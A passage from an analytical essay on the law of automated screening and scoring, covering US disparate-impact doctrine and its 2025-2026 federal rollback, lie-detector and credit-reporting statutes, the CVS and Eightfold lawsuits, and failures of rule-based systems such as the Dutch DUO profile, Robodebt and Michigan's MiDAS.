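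Applicants also seldom know their own scores, let alone other people's. Mobley had to rely on clues in his complaint, such as a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. To compare selection rates for women and men, Ruth would need to know how many of each applied and how many passed. Usually only the employer or its vendor has those numbers, and she can demand them only after a judge lets her case go forward. Public employers are easier to sue because they often publish their exam rules and results, which may be one reason so much of this law comes from cases against fire departments.

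The third problem is the money, documentation and data that scored tests require. New Haven paid its consultants $100,000 for the exams. By the Office of Legal Counsel's count, the 1978 guidelines list 19 essential items of documentation for a content study, 25 for a construct study and 34 for a criterion study. A shop that hires ten people a year could never collect enough data to run its own criterion study. It can buy a test that somebody else has validated, if the jobs are similar enough, or it can stop scoring people and rely on judgment. If it relies on judgment, the numbers may be too small to prove adverse impact, as in Clara Watson's case.

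Requiring employers to test a tool before using it would address the delay, and requiring them to publish selection rates would help with the missing evidence. New York City's audit law partly requires both, but only for tools that use the techniques it covers.

### The federal government withdraws

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped this way of proving discrimination from their civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

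On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its 1978 guidelines were unconstitutional. Effective 31 July, OPM, the federal personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations but kept its requirements that federal agencies' selection methods be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound job analysis. The law firm NT Lakis pointed out that this change had little immediate effect on private employers because the EEOC's version of the guidelines remained valid.

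The EEOC plans to withdraw that version as well. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the repeal as a final rule, with publication projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC treats most of the guidelines as interpretation and has not asked for public comments on repealing them. A separate proposal, which must go through public comment, would end the duty to keep records of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC sent the repeal to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule seems to have come out by early December.

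In July the EEOC also voted 2 to 1 to propose ending the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their staff by sex, race and type of job. The agency has required these reports since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*), and ending them would reduce what outsiders can learn about employers. In another vote in October, it withdrew its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Employers therefore have less guidance from the agency on such screening, even though a rule that rejects anyone with a conviction is among the simplest to automate.

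### The constitutional argument

The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the claim that nearly every job requirement has an adverse impact on some protected group. If an employer can be liable for the impact alone, it may resort to hidden quotas, as the bank in *Watson* warned. The Constitution doesn't let the government discriminate by race in this way, so the government can't pressure private employers into doing it either. The opinion cites New Haven as an employer that acted on race because it feared a lawsuit.

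The opinion doesn't conclude that the statute itself is invalid. It reads Title VII narrowly to avoid that result, treating adverse impact only as a way to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. This changes all three steps:

| Step | The statute | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact | The applicant shows that a particular practice causes it | The same, with strict proof of cause from the start of the case |
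| Job-relatedness | The employer must demonstrate that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Tests and similar requirements are presumed job-related, and the practice need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose |
| Alternative | A second way for the applicant to win if the employer justifies the practice | Something the applicant must prove in every case |

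The opinion lists aptitude tests and high-school diplomas among the requirements presumed to be job-related. Duke Power lost *Griggs* over those same two requirements. The Justice Department says the change allows businesses to use such methods without fear of being held liable merely because groups get different results.

Former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII has covered more than intentional discrimination since 1964, because it also prohibits practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They criticise the opinion for relying on a separate opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, while ignoring how the majority reconciled the two halves of the law. They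 also object to its use of *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about drawing voting districts by race, which they consider too different from hiring to be a guide. Finally, they say the opinion offers no evidence that employers are under pressure to make decisions by race.

The officials overstate that last point. Employers do respond to racial results. New Haven threw out an exam because of them, and the agency in *Teal* promoted an unusually large share of its Black candidates shortly before its trial. But *Ricci* already prohibits the response that worries the Office of Legal Counsel, unless the employer has strong evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case. An employer can also reduce its risk without considering anyone's race, by checking whether its test works.

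The officials' textual argument is stronger. In 1991 Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness, and a presumption in the employer's favour largely reverses that. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) likewise argues that the opinion ignores Congress's intent and would make it easier to exclude capable workers. A court could adopt the new reading only if it believed the Constitution required it to, which some judges may believe after *Callais*.

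The second step matters most for scoring tools. The managers think weekend availability matters in a shop, and it plausibly does. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, that plausible link would probably justify the points for it, even if no one had ever checked it. A vendor could defend a new model just as easily, which is why the former officials warned that the opinion would let employers use AI tools they had never validated.

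### What applicants can still use

Title VII still contains the three steps, since repealing guidelines doesn't amend a statute, and an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't bind courts. An applicant can still sue after filing a charge with the EEOC. The opinion expressly leaves aside age discrimination claims, which come under a different act, so a judge who agreed with all of it could still let the age claim against Workday continue.

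State law is the other main source of protection. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) names California and New Jersey among the states that have passed or proposed rules on testing hiring tools for discrimination, keeping records or notifying applicants. It also warns employers that buying a tool from a vendor doesn't transfer the risk, since applicants will usually sue the company that turned them down.

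The repeal also deprives employers of guidelines on how to validate a test. Courts have long accepted studies that followed them, and National Law Review describes the repeal as removing this safe harbour while leaving the liability in place. Courts may continue to apply the same principles, which come from professional testing standards and cases like *Albemarle*, but an employer that commissions a study in 2027 won't know for certain what a judge will accept.

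A private lawsuit can't fully replace a federal investigation. The EEOC could demand Target's test results before anyone sued, whereas Ruth would first have to find a lawyer willing to take her case without them. Each rejected applicant for a shop job has little money at stake, so a lawyer will usually want to represent thousands of them. A national vendor's software might have rejected that many people, but a single chain that scores applicants with its own spreadsheet may never be sued.

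## Lie detectors and credit scores: earlier laws that turned on technique

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which became law on 27 June 1988, made the choice of method decisive. It barred most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or staff but still let them give written tests of honesty. By contrast, the Supreme Court's decision in *Watson* two days later made it matter less whether an employer used a test or a supervisor's judgment.

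### A ban on devices

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse, blood pressure and skin response during questioning. An examiner then treats signs of stress as signs of lying, though honest people also get nervous. Estimates from the time ranged from 2 million to 4 million tests a year in the US. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, employers used 70 to 80 percent of them in hiring.

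The act's definition of a lie detector, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2024), names four devices, including the polygraph and the voice stress analyser, and adds "any other similar device (whether mechanical or electrical)". The device or its results must also be used to give a diagnostic opinion about a person's honesty. The act therefore covers a method only if it meets both a technique test and a functional one.

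The Labor Department's regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests, "machine-scored or otherwise", from the definition of a lie detector. An employer could therefore have a computer read an applicant's answers, estimate the risk of theft and recommend rejection without legally using a lie detector. The definition depends on whether the evidence comes from the applicant's body or answers.

Treating polygraphs differently from questionnaires makes sense if the objection to polygraphs is that stress is poor evidence of lying, or that sensors are intrusive. The distinction is harder to defend if the objection is that people lose jobs because of unreliable opinions about their honesty, since a questionnaire can produce those too.

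### Honesty tests on paper

The main study of these questionnaires is *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress. It estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 businesses gave applicants written integrity tests, mostly for less-skilled jobs such as shop assistant. Some tests asked openly about theft: "Do you think it is stealing to take small items home from work?" Others hid their purpose and asked how often the applicant blushed or made the bed. Most publishers that scored the tests themselves gave the employer a verdict like "recommend" or "not acceptable".

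It is unclear whether the ban created this market. FindLaw says that employers turned to written tests when they lost the polygraph, and gives an estimate of up to 5 million tests a year by 1990, but it has no figure from before the ban for comparison. The Office of Technology Assessment reported only that people widely believed the ban had renewed interest in written tests, which had existed since the 1920s. It also warned Congress that there was little data on how much employers used them.

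Employers had other reasons to buy the tests. Machine-scored forms are cheap, and some firms hoped that testing would help them defend lawsuits over hiring dangerous employees. The ban probably added to demand by removing a rival product that employers had used very widely, but nobody has shown by how much. The demand for these tests is therefore only weak evidence that firms will switch techniques to get around a law.

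### How many honest people failed

Most of the research on integrity tests came from the companies that sold them. In the studies that used theft as the outcome, employers hired everyone regardless of score and recorded who was later caught stealing. Between less than 1% and 6% of the people who passed were caught, while 73% to 97% of those who failed were not.

These invented figures for 1,000 new employees fall within the ranges that the agency reported:

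| | Caught stealing | Not caught stealing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | 48 | 352 | 400 |
| Passed the test | 12 | 588 | 600 |

People who failed were six times as likely to be caught stealing as people who passed (12% against 2%), so a publisher could truthfully say the test predicts theft. But 352 of the 400 people who failed, or 88%, were never caught. When employers catch only 6% of their staff stealing, a test that fails 40% of applicants will mostly fail people with no known thefts.

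Publishers replied that many of these people may have stolen without getting caught. They had some support from a survey of more than 9,000 employees, in which 35% of the shop workers who responded admitted some kind of theft. But the most common kind by far was misusing the staff discount, which 29% admitted, while only 7% admitted taking merchandise.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the research neither clearly supported nor ruled out the claim that these tests predict dishonest behaviour. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990), in *Integrity Testing*, warned that the Office's report might mislead businesses and state legislatures. Jones worked for London House, a publisher of such tests. *Integrity Tests and Law* summarises the most extensive review of the period, a University of Iowa study which found that the tests did predict theft, absenteeism and disciplinary problems.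 Both conclusions about the invented employer could still be true, because a test can predict theft even if most of the people it rejects are honest.

The agency also worried that an honest person who fails a reliable test once may fail it at every employer, because the test gives the same person much the same result every time. If an interviewer misjudges an honest applicant, the next interviewer may not. The same concern applies to any score that many employers use.

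### Minnesota and Massachusetts

Some states had tried to write broader bans. Minnesota's statute prohibited polygraphs, voice stress analysis and "any test purporting to test the honesty" of employees or applicants, a phrase that in ordinary English would include a questionnaire. In *State v. Century Camera* (1981), the state's highest court upheld the statute but read this phrase to cover only tests that claim to measure physiological changes. That reading excluded written tests and in effect turned a functional definition into a technique-based one.

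Massachusetts left its judges less room to do this. The Legislature's *Section 19B*, whose wording dates from 1985, covers a polygraph "or any other device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" that an examiner uses to detect deception, verify truthfulness or diagnose someone's honesty.

Rhode Island instead set a threshold based on how much a test influences the decision. Employers there may use integrity tests as long as the test isn't the "primary basis" of an employment decision, according to FindLaw. An employer could presumably satisfy this by giving an interview a little more weight, as under New York City's audit law.

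The weakness of the Massachusetts definition is that it depends on a test's purpose, which an employer can describe in more than one way. The Office of Technology Assessment found that test publishers were already broadening "theft" into "counterproductive behavior", which included lateness and abuse of sick leave. One test for police applicants included an item about taking money from an employer, but its developer insisted that it wasn't an integrity test. The agency doubted that anyone could write a simple definition that identified these tests fairly.

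Ruth's retail chain could likewise say that "I finish a job even when nobody checks" measures conscientiousness rather than honesty. That argument would not help the chain under a law like Colorado's, where coverage depends on the decision, not the trait the chain was trying to measure.

### Baker v. CVS

The Massachusetts statute was nearly forty years old when a job applicant used it to challenge the use of AI. Brendan Baker applied for a supply-chain job at the pharmacy chain CVS in January 2021 and took a video interview through the company HireVue. According to New England Biz Law Update (2024), the recorded questions included one about integrity. HR Dive reports that Baker alleged software from another company, Affectiva, had analysed his face. In his *Second Amended Complaint*, Baker called the interview a lie detector test and said he wouldn't have taken it if he had known.

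Under the federal act, Baker would have had to argue that software for analysing faces is a device similar to a polygraph. He could skip most of that argument under the Massachusetts law, which lists devices, mechanisms, instruments and written examinations, because almost every test is one of these. He would still have had to show that the interview was meant to judge his honesty, and CVS could have argued that no "examiner" had used or interpreted the results.

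Massachusetts also requires job applications to carry a notice that lie detector tests are illegal. CVS asked the court to dismiss Baker's claim that its application had no such notice, but Judge Patti Saris refused on 16 February 2024. Bloomberg Law's *CVS Can’t Trim Worker Suit Over AI Use Under Lie Detector Law* (2024) reports that Baker had standing to sue over the missing notice and could pursue all his claims. He settled his individual claims in July, according to Mealey's' *Man, CVS Settle Claims Employment Interview Included Undisclosed AI Lie Detector* (2024), so no court has decided whether an AI-scored interview can be a lie detector test in Massachusetts.

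The notice claim has had more influence. Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) found that nobody had tried to enforce the notice requirement for nearly 40 years before April 2023. The statute sets minimum damages of $500 per claimant, which makes class actions attractive. Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) described a wave of them. The notice has to appear on every application form, even if the employer doesn't test anyone, so it would be unfair to blame these suits on the broad definition.

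### Two kinds of credit scoring

US credit law also distinguishes between techniques, but for a much narrower purpose. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on certain grounds, and Congress added age to them in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, divides all methods of judging borrowers into two categories.

To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a credit scoring system must rest on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. It must also be developed and validated by accepted statistical methods, and revalidated periodically. Under the regulation, every other method is "judgmental".

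A judgmental system can therefore run entirely on a computer. If the retail chain offered a store card and its managers made up a points card to decide who got one, as in version A, the system would be judgmental because nobody had compared the points with repayment records. A fitted points card or boosted trees could qualify as empirically derived. A language model with a rubric probably couldn't, because its weights don't come from comparing people who repaid with people who didn't.

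| | Empirically derived system | Judgmental system |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant under 62 | The lender may score age directly | The lender may use age only to work out something else relevant, such as whether the applicant's income will last until the loan ends |
| Applicant aged 62 or over | The lender may score age, but not negatively | The same limited use, though the lender may also favour the applicant because of age |
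| Refusal | The lender owes specific reasons, taken from the factors it scored | The lender owes specific reasons, taken from the factors it reviewed |

Under the rule against negative scores for older people, a lender must give applicants aged 62 or over at least as many points for age as the younger group it favours most. If the lender's data support 5 points for applicants under 30, 12 for those aged 30 to 49, and 15 for those aged 50 to 61, anyone aged 62 or over must get at least 15.

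The duty to give reasons applies regardless of the category. A lender generally must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

This split makes more sense than the EU's or New York City's because a lender can't escape the regulation by changing technique. The technique only determines whether the lender may also score people by age, which would otherwise look like the discrimination that the act prohibits. It is reasonable to require evidence before allowing that, and a system counts as empirically derived only if it has the evidence, whereas a loan officer may simply believe that 25-year-olds are unreliable.

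Unlike New York City's audit law, this rule also gives lenders an incentive to stay within its definition. A lender that stops using its repayment records loses the permission but keeps all its duties. Small lenders can qualify by buying a system that somebody else developed. They must validate it on their own borrowers once they have enough of them, and if it fails, the law treats it as a judgmental system.

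The permission to use age is still open to criticism, because a reliable 25-year-old gets a lower score for what other people her age did, even if young borrowers as a group default more often. But that is an objection to using age at all, and lawmakers could remove the permission without changing which lenders the regulation covers.

### Reports defined by their use

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates "consumer reports" regardless of the technique used to produce them. These reports contain information bearing on matters such as a person's creditworthiness, character or way of life. The information counts if it is used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether the person can get credit, insurance or a job.

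When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill, he described a company with files on 45 million people, including details of their drinking and adultery that came largely from neighbours. Congress also worried about computers, and the debates include a warning that people's lives would become blips in "a stolid and unthinking machine". The definition can cover information from both gossip and computers because it doesn't depend on the source.

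But the act's coverage also depends on how a score is used. In 2022 a court dismissed a claim under the act over risk scores that The Retail Equation had produced about shops' customers. Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims Including CCPA Claim* (2022) explains that, although the company described itself as a consumer reporting agency, its scores weren't consumer reports because they had no bearing on anyone's eligibility for credit.

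Whether the act applies also depends on who produces the report. The report must come from a consumer reporting agency, which is an organisation that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others, for a fee or as a cooperative. If the chain scores Ruth with its own spreadsheet and doesn't share the result, the act doesn't apply.

### The Eightfold suit

On 20 January 2026 two job applicants, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, whose software large employers use to assess candidates. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, they allege that Eightfold collects information from applicants, employers and outside sources such as LinkedIn, and processes it with its own large language model. They also allege that it then ranks each applicant from 0 to 5 by "likelihood of success", and that employers typically look only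 at those near the top. Their lawyers include Jenny Yang, one of the former EEOC chairs who criticised the Justice Department's opinion on disparate impact.

The applicants say these rankings are consumer reports, which they had a right to see and correct. According to National Law Review, they don't have to prove that the algorithm was biased, and the act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. If an outside agency had supplied the false record of Ruth's second abandoned job, she could dispute it, a right Title VII doesn't give her.

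Eightfold denies the allegations and says it works with data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide. Its main argument, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), is that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency.

In its July brief, quoted in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold agrees that the act regulates agencies "regardless of the technology they use". It doesn't ask for an exemption for AI, so the two sides are arguing about where the information came from and what Eightfold supplied to employers. Contracts and data records should be more useful for answering those questions than for deciding whether a program "infers".

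Training could still affect coverage indirectly. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a company might count as an agency if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. Under that reading, a vendor that trained boosted trees on many employers' records would have been easier to cover than one that sold a hand-written points card. The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw.

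The case is now in federal court in Northern California, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). As of early December, the court did not appear to have ruled on Eightfold's motion to dismiss. If the judge accepts the company's argument, vendors could stay outside the act by supplying employers with scoring software instead of finished reports, whether the software uses a points card or a language model.

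## Recorded harm from rule-based systems

Exempting hand-written rules from AI laws matters because such rules have caused the harms those laws mostly aim to prevent, namely discrimination and wrong decisions that people can't understand or contest. Government agencies in the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan caused such harm with fairly simple rules while looking for people who had received money they weren't entitled to. The EU's AI Act applied to none of these systems at the time, but one can still ask whether its definition would cover them today.

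### The Dutch student grant

DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO gave every recipient a risk score, and its staff used the scores to help choose whom to check with a home visit. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, reproduce the whole rule:

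risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + points for mismatched records)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses, 1.1 for higher ones, 1.0 for professional colleges and 0.8 for universities. Students generally got more points the younger they were and the closer they lived to their parents. Certain mismatches in age records added up to 30 points. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

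For example, a 20-year-old living 8 km from her parents got 65 points for age and distance. She was high risk if she took the lowest vocational course, where her score was 1.2 × 65 = 78, but not if she went to university, where it was 0.8 × 65 = 52.

Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report that DUO commissioned from a Dutch non-profit, traces the rule to workshops in 2010. Officials chose the criteria from experience and what they called common sense. DUO then set the weights using data on 934 students, but nobody documented how.

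The rule didn't mention origin. In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied group figures on where students and their parents were born, and Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) followed the 2014 grant recipients through the process. "Non-European background" here means the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
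|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Chosen by staff for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Checked, no breach found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Checked, breach found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Compared with students of Dutch origin, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely to have a high-risk score, 6.2 times as likely to be checked, and 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found nothing wrong. The score contributed to the gap because these students more often took vocational courses and more often lived near their parents. But the gap grew most when staff selected students for checks. Among students with high-risk scores, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be checked.

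Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. Their instructions may explain some of the gap. Staff skipped student houses, for instance, and looked for students registered with relatives.

DUO could point out that its checks worked. Around 40% found a breach, compared with 3.6% in a random sample of students in 2014. In the table, about 60% of checks on students with a non-European background found a breach, compared with about one in six checks on everyone else. These figures seem to justify checking the first group more.

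DUO itself decided what counted as a breach, and students won one in four of the court cases, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Algorithm Audit couldn't examine whether the visits themselves were biased, and the random samples were too small to show whether any group broke the rules more often. Those samples also gave no consistent support for scoring students by education or age. Only distance had a reasonably firm link to misuse, and only for some distances, so DUO had validated at most one of its three criteria, in the sense used for employment tests.

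### How the DUO case came out

Journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023, after lawyers told them that 367 of their 376 student clients in these disputes had a migration background. The education minister ended use of the profile, and in March 2024 the consultancy PwC concluded that DUO had indirectly discriminated, as DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024) reported. The government apologised and set aside €61 million for compensation. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) goes further and classifies the profiling as discrimination by race and socio-economic status.

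The legal findings were based on laws that apply regardless of the technique a system uses. Under European discrimination law, a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage needs an objective justification. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data-protection authority held that DUO had no such justification and had therefore also breached the GDPR.

It is less clear whether the AI Act would cover the profile. Holstege and colleagues list the Act among the laws that prohibit this type of profiling, but the Act can do so only if the profile is an AI system, and Algorithm Audit concluded that DUO had used no AI. Recital 12's exclusion applies only if people alone defined the rules, so the answer depends on how somebody used data about 934 students in 2010 to set them. The profile resembles the managers' card in version A if officials read tables and picked round numbers, and is closer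 to version B if a computer fitted the weights. The points for age and distance are all multiples of five, which is consistent with either method.

A bias test would have caught the disparity in 2014 if DUO had asked for the figures on students' origin. In 2019, the year before the pandemic disrupted DUO's home visits, a duty to test only the software could have missed it. That year, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a high-risk score, partly because DUO often didn't know where their parents lived and so gave them no score. They were still 3.6 times as likely to face a check.

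Human review wouldn't have solved the problem either, because DUO already had it. Staff made every selection, and their selections widened the gap.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover supposed benefit overpayments dating back to 2010. According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, it relied heavily on "income averaging". The department spread a person's yearly income from tax data evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

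Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, so averaging annual income across fortnights gives wrong results for anybody whose earnings vary. Suppose, using invented rules simpler than the real ones, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. Tom earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. Then he loses his job, earns nothing for thirteen fortnights and correctly gets $500 in each.

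His income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpaid each fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Tom reported everything truthfully, yet the calculation puts him $5,850 in debt. Averaging would have given the right answer if he had earned $1,000 every fortnight, but people who move on and off benefits are the least likely to have steady earnings. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, singles out students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

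A wrong estimate does less harm if the agency then has to prove the debt. Under Robodebt, recipients in effect had to disprove it, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the department had rarely used averaging before, and usually with the recipient's agreement.

Australia's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government recovered over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its final report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*).

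The remedy came from ordinary benefits law, which allowed the agency to claim money back only if it was satisfied that it had overpaid the person in a particular fortnight. The agency couldn't establish that from a yearly average. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020.

If a European agency used the same averaging rule today, the AI Act would almost certainly not apply. People wrote the rule, it only requires division, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude simple averages. But a bill based on a simple calculation can still harm the person who receives it.

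Testing would have exposed the fault quickly. The department could have asked a hundred past recipients for their payslips and compared the averaged debts with the real ones. Canada's directive, which also covers rule-based systems, would at least have required an impact assessment first. Notice is a weaker safeguard here, because Robodebt's victims did get notices but needed the calculation and an agency that had to defend it.

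Human review repeatedly caught the error. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals struck down the use of income averaging in many decisions while the scheme was running. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed, and the department kept averaging other people's income.

### Michigan's fraud findings

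In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the MiDAS system to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud, with no staff involved. The system reviewed cases from as far back as 2007, according to GovTech. The agency stopped these automatic decisions in August 2015.

According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), an indicator in a claim in MiDAS could trigger an "issue", a questionnaire to the claimant, and then an overpayment and a fraud penalty. MiDAS could do only what it was programmed to do for each kind of issue.

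Honest claimants were among those harmed. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes seized wages and tax refunds, lost homes and bankruptcies. When claimants challenged the accusations, their lawyers found that the state could offer no evidence to support them.

The best-known figure about MiDAS comes from a state review, which found that 93% of more than 20,000 fraud findings the computer had made alone were false. This figure does not measure how often MiDAS was wrong across all claims, or how many frauds it missed. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) similarly reports that only 8% of fraud findings survived appeal. This is weaker evidence, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

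The agency also reviewed about 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results for the first 14,454. The agency upheld 7,582 and reversed 6,872 (47.5%). In 72% of the reversals, it had originally averaged a claimant's quarterly wages, much the same mistake that a government on the other side of the world had made independently.

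Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Applying the two error rates to 20,000 and 28,000 findings gives about 32,000 wrong findings, and one person could receive several, so 40,000 may be too high. Either figure is large for a program that ran for 22 months.

The AI Act's definition probably wouldn't cover MiDAS, because it followed rules that people had programmed, although a Bloomberg Law headline called it "faulty AI". A regulator could argue that MiDAS was an expert system, which the European Commission does count as AI, but that argument would depend on whether matching records and applying penalties amounts to reasoning. Colorado's 2026 act would include the computation, but its fraud-prevention exclusion might still leave out the decisions. A function-based law can also miss a system like this if it excludes the function the system performs.

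Checking a small random sample of cases would have been enough to stop MiDAS. With 93% of findings wrong, an official who pulled ten files at random would on average have found nine bad ones. Proper notice would also have helped. In April 2016 state auditors said that the agency needed to explain better why it accused people of fraud (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016), and Open Minds adds that poor notice had kept people from appealing in time.

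The effect of human review is harder to judge. Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as fully automated ones, but they may have been different kinds of case, and 47.5% of them were still wrong. Someone who checks the computer's finding against the same averaged wages will usually agree with it.

Claimants sued the agency in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, relying on the right to due process in Michigan's constitution. The state had already refunded money it took wrongly. In January 2024, after nearly nine years, a court approved a further US$20 million for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

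### Known failures are not a sample

DUO, Robodebt and MiDAS are famous because they went wrong. They aren't a random sample of government systems, and no complete list exists to sample from. They prove that simple rules can do serious harm on a large scale, but they can't show how often this happens. In an interview cited by Holstege and colleagues, the chair of the Dutch data-protection authority said that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in the Dutch government. The chair is well placed to know, but was giving an impression rather than a count.

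These cases also do not show that rules are worse than learned models. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that Britain's welfare department found disparities in an AI system that selects benefit claims for investigation. Agencies that pursue benefit fraud may cause harm whatever method they use, because they are under pressure to find offenders and the people they accuse have little money for lawyers.

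The comparison with officials working unaided is also unclear, because the only two cases with evidence on it conflict. At DUO, staff's selections were more skewed than the scores. In Michigan, the computer did worse alone than with staff involved, and a law professor told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS produced far more fraud findings per case than people once had. Neither comparison is fair, because DUO's staff worked from the scores and Michigan's staff may have handled different cases.

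A better answer would require a register of all systems in use, whatever their technique, and audits of a random sample of them. A register limited to AI would leave out most of the systems to be compared.

### Are written rules easier to correct?

Defenders of an exemption can accept all this and still argue that hand-written rules need less regulation, because anyone can read them, spot the mistake and fix it. With a learned model, even the developer may struggle to say what went wrong. In *Understanding algorithms*, the Netherlands Court of Audit also favours stricter standards for self-learning algorithms because staff will be less involved, though it expects those algorithms to make better decisions.

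This argument has some merit. DUO's rule fits on a page or two, and anyone with a calculator can work out a student's score. Whiteford could explain Robodebt's flaw in a sentence and did so publicly in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. But if readable rules were easy to correct, these faults should have been short-lived.

| System | How long the fault lasted | Who could see it | What ended it |
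|---|---|---|---|
| DUO's profile | 2012 to 2023 | Anyone, in principle: the criteria were public from 2012 | A journalists' investigation |
| Robodebt | July 2015 to November 2019 | Tribunals, lawyers and academics, by 2017 at the latest | A Federal Court case |
| MiDAS without staff | October 2013 to August 2015 | Claimants and their lawyers, from the results | The agency, after public criticism |

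DUO's criteria appeared in letters to parliament and in court judgments, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, lawyers, campaign groups or the press had warned DUO about bias in them during most of that time. DUO reviewed the profile in 2018 or 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, but checked only whether it used origin directly. The criteria already showed that it didn't. The unequal effect isn't visible in the rule. Finding it requires combining the rule with data on who lives where and who studies what, and the same is true for a neural network.

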